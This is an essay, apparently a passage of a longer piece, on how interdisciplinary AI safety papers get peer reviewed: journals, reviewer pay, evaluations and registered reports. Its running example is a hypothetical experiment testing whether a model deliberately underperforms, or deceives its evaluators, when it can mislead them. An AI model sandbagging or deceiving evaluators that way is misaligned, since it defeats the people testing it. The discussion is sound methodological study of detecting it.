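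TMLR's yearly submission limits are less of an obstacle. They follow a rule from *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (2026), under which organisers set one limit for people who always work alone and another for people who always work in teams of a given size. TMLR allows two papers a year for solo authors and nine for people whose papers all have nine authors, and doubles both limits for its reviewers and action editors. If the machine learning researcher submits the experiment alone and doesn't review for TMLR, she uses half her yearly allowance, even if the editor desk-rejects the paper.

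A more serious problem can arise if referees' comments change one of the papers. Suppose TMLR publishes the experiment with the original definition of deception. Eight months later, a referee at a philosophy journal offers a counterexample, a simple model that has no concept of evaluators. The philosopher agrees and revises the definition to require that the model represent the evaluators' beliefs. This improves the definition, but the experiment never tested for such representations. Its third condition shows only that the model does better when it can't mislead anyone.

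The policy paper might then cite the philosophy paper for the definition of deception and the TMLR paper for evidence that models deceive. Both citations would be accurate and both papers would have passed expert review, but the papers would use different definitions of deception. A policy referee who trusted the citations would have no reason to compare them. In a single paper, the philosopher's co-authors would have had to revise the experiment or weaken the conclusion before publication to fit her changed definition.

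The team could reduce this risk by holding back the policy paper until the other two are final, although philosophy journals are so slow that the delay could be a serious drawback. It could also post the complete three-part paper as a preprint before splitting it, since TMLR permits overlap with preprints. Readers would then have the whole argument in one place, and the team could update it when a referee's comments changed one of the parts. However, no journal would have reviewed the connections between the parts unless the team also published the full version in one, such as the planned Alignment journal.

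## The Alignment Journal and the ILIAD proceedings

The Alignment Journal, which is devoted to AI alignment, opened to general submissions in October 2026. It pays its reviewers, lets people volunteer to review a particular paper, and plans to print a reviewer's account of each paper beside the abstract. Some of its founders had already tried parts of this approach at ILIAD, a small conference series on mathematical approaches to alignment.

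### The case against a journal

People in the field had proposed a safety journal several times before anyone founded one. *Academic AI Safety Journal*, a short funding proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the usual reasons: academics could work on safety without having to fit it into other topics, the field would gain status, and better peer review would reduce groupthink.

The two main objections to the proposal were that a separate journal might isolate safety research, much of which already appeared at the best conferences, and that journals matter "100x less than conferences in ML". One commenter considered the risk of isolation decisive, and added that status takes a long time to build and that better peer review is an illusion.

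Nobody measured the factor of 100, but the objection does apply to the machine learning researcher on the deception-audit team. The Alignment Journal is archival, so she would give up a possible NeurIPS paper by publishing there. Her co-authors work in fields that respect journal publications, but a philosophy department may not give much credit for a journal it has never heard of.

However, the choice between a conference and a journal is becoming less sharp. In October 2026 the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) began accepting papers all year. It had always published the papers from the Reinforcement Learning Conference but reviewed them in one yearly batch, and its organisers found that this led to reviewers being chosen more for their availability than their expertise. Editors will now choose reviewers for each paper, and authors will still present at the conference. The Alignment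 Journal has no conference, though its organisers say they could add one later.

### Nine papers from the first ILIAD conference

About 120 people attended the first ILIAD conference, in Berkeley in 2024. Its organisers wanted a publication that would connect the Alignment Forum with universities. They say some academics think alignment researchers are sloppy and keep redoing existing work, while some alignment researchers think academics are slow and can't abandon failed approaches. The organisers see much truth in both complaints.

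The first issue of the Proceedings of ILIAD had nine workshop papers and came out more than eight months after the conference. The organisers call the delay "silly" and think two months should be the maximum. They also assigned each submitting author two papers at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. Even a small venue for a single field needs to match papers with reviewers, since an expert in decision theory may know little about statistical physics. The organisers thought the papers were good overall, but found it harder than expected to apply a consistent standard.

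For the second issue, linked to the 2025 conference, ODYSSEY, they planned to post submissions publicly during review, accept unsolicited reviews and pay for useful ones. They said that for an unusual paper they would ask whether the topic is worth studying and whether another venue could review it substantially better. They would rather review a worthwhile paper imperfectly than see nobody review it. When a reader asked about a paper combining game theory with percolation theory (the mathematics of how things spread through random networks), they said it sounded fine but that they might want the authors' help in finding qualified reviewers.

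The criterion for the ILIAD proceedings is whether at least a few researchers would find a paper significantly more useful than what already exists, rather than whether it is novel enough to "deserve" publication. This would suit the deception-audit paper, because a regulator's adviser might find it more useful than three separate literatures. But the proceedings are non-archival, which limits their value to an author who needs a formal publication.

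### The opening in October 2026

The organisers first invited selected authors and said the journal would open to everyone in October. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that the journal was open for submissions, as planned.

The Alignment Journal's homepage at the time listed four papers under review and none published. One gives conditions under which a panel of misaligned AI systems can safely approve another system's actions. Another models how an AI system trained on an imperfect stand-in for human values could end in catastrophe. A third proves that sufficiently general agents must contain a model of their environment, and the fourth reviews the limitations of methods for controlling superintelligent AI. None of the four is mainly about regulation. The journal appeared to have filled three of the nine reviewer places for these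 papers, and two papers had no reviewers yet.

Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. They usually recruit an action editor to handle each paper, and they hear appeals as a full board. Most come from machine learning, mathematics or related fields, but the board also includes the philosopher Seth Lazar and the statistician Tim Rudner, whose interests include regulating advanced models. The deception-audit paper could therefore reach an editor who understood its less technical parts.

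### Correctness, insight and value

Correctness is one of the Alignment Journal's three criteria for judging papers. A paper's claims must be "worthy of belief", whether they rest on arguments, proofs or experiments. Authors must also give each caveat the prominence its seriousness deserves, in the abstract if necessary. The deception-audit team would have to state in its abstract that a capable model might see through all three conditions.

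Insight means advancing a principled understanding of intelligent systems. Under this heading, the journal says that strict scientific novelty is "not necessarily required" and that it will accept insightful synthesis or work that translates ideas between fields. The deception-audit team wouldn't have to prove it was the first to define deception causally, but it would have to show that alignment researchers can learn something from its use of the definition here.

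The third criterion, value, is that a paper should be "the most valuable thing to read now for at least some alignment researchers". This is more demanding than TMLR's requirement that some of its readers would be interested. A paper can therefore be correct and insightful but still not valuable enough. For papers that might be useful to someone at some time, the Alignment Journal's editors suggest arXiv or a venue that judges only correctness.

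Editors also require that the significance of a paper's main claim survive "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", a test that should appeal to philosophers. Theorems, formal frameworks and "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong" can all pass. The test suits definitions better than ICML's requirement that positions be falsifiable.

The journal rejects several kinds of paper without review, including benchmarks and datasets, surveys without deep synthesis, position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and interpretability papers that report what researchers found in a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. It also rejects tests of what models can do, or tend to do, without a theoretical or conceptual advance. It welcomes negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea if the authors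 can explain the failure.

### Whether the deception-audit paper would qualify

Editors would probably desk-reject the experiment alone. If the team deleted its one model, it would also lose the scores of 70, 45 and 68, leaving readers with a test design but no account of what the test detects.

The definition and the experiment have a much better chance together. The definition would still hold if the model were deleted, and the experiment would provide evidence about whether the definition picks out something real. The journal's editors especially welcome "rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier AI systems" and work that connects alignment to moral philosophy, decision theory or several other subjects. An account of deception arguably belongs more to the philosophy of language and action than to moral philosophy, but the editors describe their list as suggestive.

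The audit rule is the obstacle because it tells regulators when to accept a test score, which is plainly governance. The journal is currently unlikely to review papers on "societal impacts, ethics, and governance of AI", though it may consider them later. It does welcome moral philosophy, but it probably wants work on what an aligned system would value, not ethics papers that assess particular uses of AI.

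The team could rewrite the rule as a protocol with a guarantee, which is one of the contributions the journal lists. Suppose again that the exercises are independent trials and that an honest model solves 70 per cent of them on average. The gap between the highest and lowest of its three scores will exceed about 3.3 standard errors one time in twenty. With 100 exercises per condition, that is

$$3.3 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{100}} \approx 0.15$$

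or 15 points. A 15-point limit would therefore fail an honest model about 5 per cent of the time, whereas the five-point limit in the draft would fail it about two times in three. The wider limit would still catch a model whose true success rates were 70 per cent in the first condition and 45 per cent in the second more than nine times in ten.

This version makes a claim about what the test can detect and leaves regulators to decide whether to require the test. The guarantee holds only if a deceptive model behaves differently across the conditions. A reviewer could attack that assumption, but it would at least be explicit. Questions about who pays the auditor and who can demand access to the model would need a separate paper.

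The team could also present the experiment at a conference first, then send the journal a version that adds the definition and the analysed protocol, so reviewers would see how the parts fit together. Like JMLR, the journal considers substantial expansions of conference and workshop papers, and it gives new theoretical results as an example of a sufficient addition. Adding only the proofs or background that the conference paper left out would not be enough.

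### From public listing to signed review

A paper has to be on a recognised preprint server before submission. The journal makes exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server won't take, which should help when arXiv refuses a position paper or review.

Papers that pass the Alignment Journal's desk check appear on a public list, where anyone can volunteer to review them. SciPost Physics, which has a similar list, invites any researcher to submit a report. The Alignment Journal assesses volunteers' expertise as it does that of other potential reviewers. Its editors also look for reviewers themselves, have experimented with suggestions from language models, and would typically invite no more than one person whom the authors suggest.

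A philosopher of language could therefore volunteer to review the deception-audit paper without belonging to any conference's reviewer pool, but only if she knew the list existed. The organisers planned to announce papers on their website, X and the Alignment Forum, which will mostly reach people who already follow alignment research. When a paper needs a reviewer from outside the field, the authors' own suggestion may be more useful than the public list.

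Volunteers might also be the authors' friends or rivals. The organisers think volunteers are probably less biased than reviewers whom authors suggest, which is plausible, but they have no data yet. Another drawback of the list is that readers can work out which papers the journal reviewed but never published.

Under the plan the organisers published before the launch, reviewers know who the authors are but remain anonymous to them. Authors and reviewers discuss the paper in something like a private, moderated forum thread. A reviewer can ask a question before writing a full report, so a philosopher unsure whether the draft defines deception or lying could find out in a day instead of writing three pages based on a misreading. Both authors and reviewers may use language models freely, whereas the NeurIPS position track requires people to write the paper. The journal may also supply a report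 from a specialised AI reviewing service, probably after the human reviewers have posted theirs so that it doesn't anchor them.

The journal releases reviewers' names by default when it accepts a paper and keeps them anonymous when it rejects one, though the authors can choose to publish the discussion of a rejected paper. A reviewer who recommends acceptance is therefore putting her name to that judgement, while recommending rejection carries much less risk. This could make reviewers more careful about what they approve, but it could also make cautious reviewers too quick to reject an unfamiliar argument. The organisers acknowledge that reviewers could still "torpedo good papers unjustly" and remain anonymous.

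### A reviewer abstract from ODYSSEY

Each accepted paper is supposed to appear with a reviewer abstract, a short public account in which one of the reviewers describes the paper's content, strengths and limits. The journal's website now calls this a "review summary". The authors don't have to endorse it, but they can ask for changes and, as a last resort, withdraw the paper. The organisers worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the wording, but they report very little conflict at ODYSSEY.

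One of the ODYSSEY examples accompanies Abram Demski's "Communication & Trust", a paper about updateless decision theory (UDT). Roughly, a UDT agent acts on the policy it would have chosen before making its observations. Demski asks when such an agent would trust its own theory enough not to modify itself. In the abstract, he places the paper in a line of earlier work and says that communication between "agent-moments" (the same agent at different times) can relieve pressures to self-modify.

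Daniel Alexander Herrmann begins the reviewer abstract with the paper's formal account of a "fair" decision problem, which he thinks may be the paper's more significant contribution. A fair problem is roughly one that doesn't penalise a decision procedure for anything except its pattern of decisions. Demski's abstract doesn't mention fairness. A decision theorist with no interest in UDT could easily skip the paper after reading Demski's abstract and decide to read it after reading Herrmann's.

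Herrmann then explains the two main theorems. In certain fair problems, an agent that believes it will follow its own advice never strictly prefers to modify itself. Under further conditions, that belief is self-fulfilling. He warns that the theorems rely on strong assumptions, and that people hoping for new mathematics "may find the proofs anticlimactic", because the contribution is conceptual clarification.

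This is much more useful than a score for originality. A mathematician and a philosopher could give the paper a 2 and a 4 without really disagreeing, and the average of 3 wouldn't show why their scores differed. Another ODYSSEY reviewer calls the main result of a paper by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson on randomly initialised neural networks "a fairly straightforward extension of known results" but still useful.

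Herrmann's most detailed criticism is that Demski's framework treats two different situations in the same way. In one, two copies of an agent exist at once, and one sees red while the other sees green. In the other, a single agent might see either colour. This assumption suits UDT better than it suits theories that update on observations, so the framework is a poor way to compare them. Herrmann credits Demski with being open about this. A newcomer would probably have needed hours with the paper to find the problem.

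The reviewer abstract has weaknesses too. Herrmann says that the assumptions need careful scrutiny, but not whether he or another reviewer checked the proofs. In its instructions, the journal asks for the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relationship to earlier work in about 150 to 500 words, but doesn't ask who checked what. This could be a serious omission for the deception-audit paper, because an official would want to know whether anyone had read the third prompt and whether any reviewer understood regulation.

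Only one reviewer normally writes the abstract, so it can also leave out another reviewer's dissent. The organisers recognise that the writer may repeat their own first report, and have considered asking editors to write the abstract instead. They prefer reviewers partly because editors are unpaid and don't read the papers as closely.

### What reviewers would earn

In the example schedule that the organisers published before the launch, a reviewer's pay in dollars is

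$$P = q(100 + 20n) + 100w + 300a$$

where $n$ is the number of pages without appendices, $q$ is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise, $w$ is the number of weeks before the four-week deadline, and $a$ is 1 if the reviewer also writes the reviewer abstract and 0 if not.

For a standard review of a 20-page paper, submitted a week early, this gives

$$(100 + 20 \times 20) + 100 = 600$$

For an excellent review of the same paper, submitted two weeks early by the person who writes the abstract, it gives

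$$2 \times (100 + 20 \times 20) + 200 + 300 = 1{,}500$$

For a paper of this length, the higher rate for an excellent review adds as much pay as submitting five weeks early, so reviewers have little reason to rush if they think a slower review would earn that rate. The journal's homepage confirms that it pays reviewers and offers a bonus for early reviews, but it doesn't give the amounts.

ODYSSEY used a simpler scheme of $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for the abstract. With 2.5 reviews per paper at an average of $300, the total was about $850. If the new journal also had 2.5 reviews of a 20-page paper, half of them excellent and all a week early, it would pay

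$$2.5 \times (750 + 100) + 300 = 2{,}425$$

or nearly three times as much. The organisers think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable, since they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

Paying by the page makes interdisciplinary papers expensive to review. If the full deception-audit paper is 35 pages long and needs three reviewers, their base pay comes to $2,400, compared with $800 for two reviewers of a 15-page technical paper. The organisers accept that editors on a budget would favour shorter papers, and argue that this may be right because long papers take more of reviewers' time. But a paper written for readers in three disciplines may need the extra length to be understood.

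Appendices don't count towards the page total, although the organisers might adjust the rule for unusually long ones. If the team put its prompts in an appendix, including the third one with the accidental hint, a reviewer would earn nothing extra for reading them unless the editor noticed the effort and rated the review excellent.

### What happened when a medical journal paid reviewers

The best evidence on whether paying reviewers works comes from medicine. In *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, Cotton, Alam and colleagues report an experiment at Critical Care Medicine between September 2023 and March 2024. Every two weeks, the journal switched between offering $250 to everyone it invited to review an original research report and offering no payment.

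| | No payment | $250 offer |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 301 | 414 |
| People who agreed to review | 144 (48%) | 218 (53%) |
| Completed reviews | 127 (42%) | 206 (50%) |
| Median time to complete | 12 days | 11 days |
| Median quality score out of 100 | 75 | 75 |

Half of the paid invitations led to a review, compared with 42 per cent of the unpaid ones. The odds of a completed review were 1.36 times as high with payment, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.01 to 1.84, so the true effect could be very small. The difference in how many people agreed to review could easily be due to chance. Some of the benefit seems to have come from more people finishing the reviews they had agreed to, since 94 per cent did so with payment and 88 per cent without.

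The extra reviews were expensive because the journal also paid people who would have reviewed for free. Per 100 invitations, payment produced about 7.6 more reviews and cost about $12,400, or roughly $1,600 for each additional review. An editor who offered no payment could expect to get another review by sending two or three more invitations, though this would take some time. Cotton and colleagues estimate that paying for every review would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year.

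Payment did not improve the reviews, according to the editors who scored them. The Alignment Journal's scheme might still do so, because it would pay more and double the base rate for high-quality reviews, whereas the medical journal paid the same amount for a poor review as for an excellent one. Payment might also have a larger effect on speed than it did at the medical journal. Cotton and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at an economics journal, where a $100 gift card cut the median review time by eight days.

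The main question for the deception-audit paper is whether payment would persuade a philosopher or a lawyer to review for a journal they don't know. The medical trial is discouraging, since payment had no clear effect on whether people agreed to review. But Critical Care Medicine was asking specialists to review for an established journal in their own field, and the Alignment Journal would sometimes be asking more of reviewers. Its organisers hope payment will reassure sceptical experts that they aren't wasting their time.

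The organisers' own experience is less informative. Reviewers at ODYSSEY sent their first reports promptly but were slow to answer authors, which might be a reason to pay reviewers for the whole discussion. But the organisers reported this before they had sent out the payments or surveyed the participants, and conference deadlines could explain the prompt first reports.

### Conflicts of interest and the field's own money

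Under the example schedule, someone has to decide which reviews are excellent. An editor who does this could favour her friends or appear to reward the verdict she wanted. ILIAD's organisers promised to pay for positive and negative reviews alike, but the new schedule gives reviewers a small incentive to recommend acceptance. Only accepted papers get a reviewer abstract, so a reviewer can earn the $300 bonus for writing one only if the paper is accepted. If three reviewers are equally likely to write it, acceptance is worth an average of $100 to each. The journal could avoid this by choosing someone to draft the abstract before the decision and paying for the draft either way.

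Some of the best reviewers can't accept payment. The organisers expect that most people at government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and foreign graduate students on education visas, would have to refuse it. The institute tests advanced models, so its staff would be an obvious choice to review the three-condition test. Reviewers can have their fee donated to a non-profit instead, but the organisers admit this is a much weaker incentive.

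The money comes largely from inside the field. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund paid for the first year, with further support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. NTT Research, where the managing editor Riedel is a senior research scientist, provides in-kind support. In its first announcement, the Alignment Journal acknowledged that funders would "naturally influence" how it develops. Funders that specialise in AI safety may well also support some of the authors and reviewers. If so, the journal could use the field's own money to certify its work to outsiders, and Transformer's complaint about a parallel system of funding and self-publication would also apply to peer review.

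The organisers are trying to avoid this by recruiting reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, and most of the senior editors hold university posts. Advisory board members can act as ombudsmen, hearing complaints against senior and managing editors. But several advisers and at least one senior editor also work for AI developers. If the deception-audit experiment used a model from one of those companies, its employees should have no part in the decision. The organisers had not yet decided on a conflict-of-interest policy when they set out their plans.

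They have promised to publish figures on turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction, and to continue the journal only if the community's response is good. If it closes, its accepted papers will stay online. Readers could still find the deception-audit paper, but the philosopher would have a defunct journal on her CV and, under the archival rule, could not publish the same work elsewhere.

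## Review practices that existing venues could adopt

A new journal may take years to earn a reputation, so the deception-audit team would gain more if established venues changed how they review. Four changes seem most relevant to a paper like theirs: dividing the review among specialists, publishing evaluations without an accept-or-reject decision, giving critics a conference track, and reviewing experiments before anyone runs them.

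### Reviewing a paper part by part

Editors usually ask every reviewer to judge the whole paper. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking reviewers to judge only the parts within their expertise, which might also persuade more people to agree to review. Some venues already do this for certain papers, including the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science and journals that recruit a statistician only to check the statistics.

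An interdisciplinary safety paper would need someone responsible for the connections between its parts, a role Aczel and colleagues don't propose. The editor could begin by listing the paper's main claims and asking each reviewer which ones they can judge. For the deception-audit paper, the list might look like this:

| Claim | Who could judge it |
|---|---|
| The three prompts differ only in what they tell the model about its evaluators | Machine learning researcher |
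| The causal definition separates deception from error and caution | Philosopher |
| Regulators could require all three test runs | Policy analyst |
| The recovery from 45 to 68 is evidence of deception as the paper defines it | Connecting reader |
| Three similar scores are a good reason to trust a low one | Connecting reader |

The connecting reader could be the area chair or an extra reviewer. She wouldn't need to be an expert in all three fields, but she would have to read everything and notice when one part depends on something that another part doesn't establish. If the philosopher persuaded the team to change its definition of deception, for example, she would ask whether the experiment still fit the new definition.

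Aczel and colleagues cite a systematic review of 22 randomised trials of peer-review practices, in which adding a statistical reviewer improved manuscripts more than any other change. Trials in medicine found that reminding reviewers to use checklists and reporting guidelines did not improve their reviews. If this pattern holds in machine learning, recruiting a philosopher should help more than giving the existing reviewers better instructions, which is mostly what NeurIPS's contribution types do. However, a manuscript can improve in the sense used here, for example by reporting its results more clearly, and still reach a false conclusion. The finding may also not transfer to philosophers, who agree far less than statisticians do on what to check.

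Dividing the work leaves fewer people checking each part. Adding a second technical reviewer to the mixed panel would cut its chance of missing the hint in the third prompt from 50 to 25 per cent, if the two worked independently, but the paper would need four reviewers instead of three. Journals had to send about 2.4 invitations to secure each reviewer in 2018, up from 1.9 in 2013, so the editor could expect to send about ten invitations instead of seven. Nobody checks the connecting reader's work, and she is also hard to find because, as Laudel pointed out, a new synthesis has no established experts.

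The editor must also decide how much each report counts. Aczel and colleagues recommend that editors rank problems by how much depends on them, starting with whether the design can answer the research question. A problem that basic needs fixing even if only one reviewer sees it, so the philosopher and the policy analyst could no longer outvote the one person who had noticed the hint. This rule creates more work for editors, and it succeeds only if they can tell a fatal flaw from a minor one in a field that may not be their own. Aczel and colleagues suggest sharing the job among two or more action editors, which for this paper could mean one from machine learning and one from philosophy.

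### Publishing evaluations without a verdict

However a venue divides up the reviewing, it usually uses the reports to accept or reject the paper. The Unjournal, a non-profit led by the economist David Reinstein, doesn't make that decision. Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025) describe the policy in *Public Research Evaluation* as "No accept/reject". The organisation publishes evaluations of papers already online elsewhere, mostly in economics and quantitative social science.

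The Unjournal's team looks for papers that matter for global priorities, and also takes suggestions and submissions. If a paper looks rigorous and clear enough, and public evaluation seems likely to be useful, a manager commissions experts to evaluate it. They write something like a referee report and give the paper percentile ratings on several criteria, relative to other serious research in the same area. They also give a range for their uncertainty and say what tier of journal the paper belongs in. The authors can respond, and the manager writes a summary. The Unjournal then publishes all of this with a DOI, though evaluators may stay anonymous. Authors can submit the paper to a journal at any time.

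Under rates dated August 2024, The Unjournal pays evaluators at least $200 for a prompt and complete evaluation, or $400 if they are experienced. With prizes and other incentives, it commits to an average of at least $450 each. Two evaluations therefore cost at least $900 on average, before counting the manager's time. Authors pay nothing, and the money comes from the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The latter also supports the Alignment Journal.

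In May 2025, The Unjournal published two evaluations of a 2023 AI governance survey. Schuett and colleagues had asked experts what companies building advanced AI should do to make it safer, and found broad support for nearly every proposed practice. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that both evaluators rated the paper highly, and disclose a minor conflict of interest in one of the evaluations.

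The criticisms are more useful than the ratings. *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (Reinstein and Pacchiardi, 2025) quotes an evaluator who worried that the sample favoured people already inclined towards strict safety norms, and who noted that over 40 per cent of respondents worked at the AI companies. The survey had also drawn some of its practices from what those companies were already doing or planning, so their staff may have been endorsing their own employers' practices. Respondents could also endorse outside audits without having to consider whether they would still want them if the audits significantly delayed a product.

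Suppose the deception-audit team cited this survey as evidence that experts support outside audits. A policy referee who knew only that the survey had passed peer review might accept the claim. A referee who had read the evaluations would ask how many respondents would still support the three-condition test if it delayed a release by a month.

The same approach would avoid averaging reviewers' assessments of the deception-audit paper. Reviewers could write in a public evaluation that the experiment is sound but familiar and that the audit rule is original but untested. A regulator and a philosopher could then each use the assessments relevant to their work.

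The ratings themselves deserve less confidence. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compares The Unjournal's experts with a language model and treats the human evaluations as a "high-quality but noisy" standard. That fits with a meta-analysis of 45 studies, cited by Aczel and colleagues, which found an average correlation of only 0.34 between two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript.

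By June 2025 The Unjournal had published 37 evaluation packages, which shows that the process works but not that it helps readers make better decisions. The process is also slow for AI research, since the survey was about two years old when its evaluations came out. The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026), a page for a team discussion in April, acknowledges that the organisation hasn't committed to a clear strategy for AI. The team was still considering whether to evaluate a widely discussed forum post from October 2025 about the limits of reinforcement learning. It believed that nobody had independently audited the post's calculations, but that it was too late for a rapid response. The same page raises the question of whether The Unjournal should take on technical safety research. Until it does, it is better suited to reviewing the audit rule than the hacking experiment.

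An evaluation without a verdict leaves authors without an accepted paper. The Unjournal concedes that universities and funders may take years to give credit for its evaluations. Such an evaluation would probably not satisfy arXiv's rule on position papers either. Peer Community In, which also reviews preprints, does recommend papers, and more than 130 journals accept its recommendations, often without reviewing the paper again.

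### A conference track for critiques

Some errors come to light only after publication, when people try to build on a paper. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that machine learning conferences have no editorial board that could remove a flawed paper and no standard way to attach a correction. They propose a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where researchers could publish challenges to earlier papers, including their own.

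Several examples illustrate the problems with current practice. In 2022, ICML gave an Outstanding Paper award to a paper on training private models with condensed data. Critics replied that the method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline, and that its proof assumed something stronger than the result being proved. A peer-reviewed critique of another paper, a famous one, attracted only 2 per cent as many citations as the paper did. Many critiques appear only as blog posts or on Twitter, where the outcome can depend on who has more followers.

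In the proposed track, reviewers would check that a critique is correct, concerns something central to the original paper, and helps the field instead of just attacking people. They would also consider how influential the original work is and how far the critique changes what researchers believe. The original authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to their paper. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot. As an example submission, they wrote a separate critique of a paper that ICLR had chosen for an oral presentation in 2025, using the paper's own evidence and code to argue that its central claim lacks support.

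The main drawback would be more reviewing at conferences that are already short of reviewers. The track could also publish mistaken critiques and damage good work. Schaeffer and colleagues cite researchers who disputed a method for making image classifiers harder to fool, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Schaeffer and colleagues propose strict standards and possibly several rounds of discussion between authors and reviewers, which would add to the work.

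In 2025, the NeurIPS position paper track published a proposal for a "refutations and critiques" track at machine learning conferences, but no large conference seems to have opened one so far. Li (2025) takes up the idea in *A Case for a "Refutations and Critiques" Track in Statistics Journals*, after finding what he considers critical errors in the proofs of two published statistics papers. He suggests that arXiv could host the track.

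NeurIPS has come closest to adopting such a practice, making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track for its December 2026 meeting. The challenge began at ICLR in 2018 as an invitation to repeat published experiments. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) explains that novelty is a poor standard for such studies, since they don't propose new architectures or beat records, and calls a careful failure to reproduce a result "a genuine contribution". TMLR must accept a paper before it can enter the track. Under NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, a committee then checks only whether the paper suits the track, and the paper does not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings.

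Either kind of track would catch the hint in the third prompt only if the critic read the prompt closely or wrote her own version. If she reruns the deception-audit team's code with the original prompts, the hint is still there, the model again solves about 68 exercises, and she reports that the result holds up. This is why Schaeffer and colleagues wanted a broader name than "Reproducibility", since a result can be reproducible and still not mean what its authors think. The NeurIPS track also takes studies that extend a finding to new settings, so a critic who rewrote the prompt could probably submit there.

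Rerunning experiments is getting cheaper. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face invited people to test ICML papers with coding agents and offered the first 750 eligible participants $20 each in computing credit (Hugging Face, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, 2026). According to a third-party summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days, and 23 per cent of the papers had at least one claim that an automated judge marked as falsified or contested. Those papers are not necessarily wrong, because different teams got conflicting results on 242 papers, and some agents ran only small-scale versions of the experiments or lacked the necessary files.

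Coding agents won't help much with the definition of deception. A philosopher with a counterexample could submit it to a critique track, but the reviewers would probably be machine learning researchers, who might dismiss it as a quibble about a word. A philosophy journal would be a better place for it, though regulators who had adopted the audit rule might never see it there. And because the proposed track favours critiques of influential work, mistakes in a little-known interdisciplinary paper could go uncorrected for a long time.

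### Reviewing the method before the results

In a registered report, reviewers assess the research question and method before the authors collect any data. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results. The authors then run the study, and the reviewers check that the study followed the plan and that the conclusions are reasonable.

The deception-audit team would submit its three prompts, the list of exercises, the choice of model and its planned analysis. It would also have to say in advance which results would count against its hypothesis. For instance, if the model did no better in the third condition than in the second, the team couldn't attribute the drop to deception. Fixing the definition at this stage would stop the team from quietly adjusting it to fit the scores.

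This guards against selective reporting, which can mislead readers even when every published number is accurate. Suppose an honest model solves 70 per cent of the exercises on average, whatever the prompt says. A drop of 13 points between two runs of 100 exercises is then about two standard errors, and happens by chance about 2.3 per cent of the time. But if the team tries 20 different warnings, each against a fresh run of the routine prompt, the chance of seeing at least one such drop is

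$$1 - (1 - 0.023)^{20} \approx 0.37$$

A paper that reported only that warning would look convincing. The 25-point drop in the example is too large to explain this way, but the team could still mislead readers about how common the behaviour is by testing ten models and describing only the one that underperformed.

Expensive safety experiments have the most to gain from review before they are run. If a test needs weeks of computing time or access to an unreleased model, the team may get only one attempt. A reviewer who spots an unintended hint in the test beforehand can have it removed, but the same comment after the experiment could lead to rejection. A promise to publish whatever the result also matters more when a study is expensive, because researchers may avoid a question if they fear that a dull answer will be unpublishable. Such an answer can still be useful, since a regulator would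 want to know that a model did not underperform on purpose.

A reader asked the Alignment Journal's organisers whether they would accept papers based on experimental setup. One organiser replied that this was probably a low priority. He expected publication bias to be a smaller problem for the foundational and conceptual work the journal wants than for experimental psychology or economics, and compared the idea to preregistering numerical mathematics. Another commenter thought the format could still be valuable for expensive computational experiments, and recalled complaints that researchers who promote AI's capabilities mainly report their successes, while safety researchers pick out the most alarming failures.

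The organiser agreed that selective reporting was a problem but doubted that one journal could fix it, because authors could take unregistered work elsewhere if the Alignment Journal required them to register their plans. He also thought registration was too cumbersome for exploratory research, and feasible mainly for late-stage medical trials or for "big contentious question[s] requiring a decisive experiment".

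His first point is a good argument against making registration compulsory, but not against offering it. Authors who chose it could show sceptics that they hadn't gone looking for an alarming result. The question of whether advanced models deceive their evaluators is surely both big and contentious. Nobody in the exchange cited a trial of registered reports in AI safety, so we don't know how many authors would choose the format.

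Exploration is a harder problem. The team may have had to try several prompts before it understood what it was looking for, and a good plan often comes out of such tinkering. It could explore with one model and then register a confirmatory test on another. Delay is also a problem, because the developer might replace the model before the team could test it. TMLR's median time to a decision for shorter papers is 97 days, and approving the plan could take as long. The team couldn't easily use arXiv to put its plan on record in the meantime.

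The philosophical part of the paper gains little from this. An experimenter can describe a method without knowing the result, but a philosopher who has set out her argument in enough detail for review has already written the paper. She also can't commit to a definition in advance, because her research involves revising it in response to counterexamples. At most, she could list some difficult cases beforehand and promise to report how the definition handles each. That would make it harder to leave out the awkward ones, although she would still be choosing the list.

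### Which problem each proposal addresses

| Proposal | Main problem it addresses | Main evidence | Main weakness for the deception-audit paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-by-part review | Missing expertise | Trials of adding a statistical reviewer | Hard to find someone to judge the connections |
| Public evaluation | Lost information | 37 packages by June 2025, with no test of their effect on readers | No acceptance to show an employer |
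| Critique track | Lost information about errors found later | Individual cases, and a narrower track at NeurIPS | Few reviewers for philosophical critiques |
| Registered reports | Selective reporting | No trial in AI safety cited in the exchange | Little use for the definition |

None of the four practices mainly addresses unclear criteria. Part-by-part review helps somewhat, because the philosopher no longer has to decide whether a hacking experiment is good machine learning, and The Unjournal's separate ratings at least show which quality an evaluator is judging. But if a philosopher and an engineer disagree about whether a new definition is a contribution at all, none of these practices will resolve the disagreement. A venue can settle it only by changing its criteria, as TMLR did when it dropped novelty.

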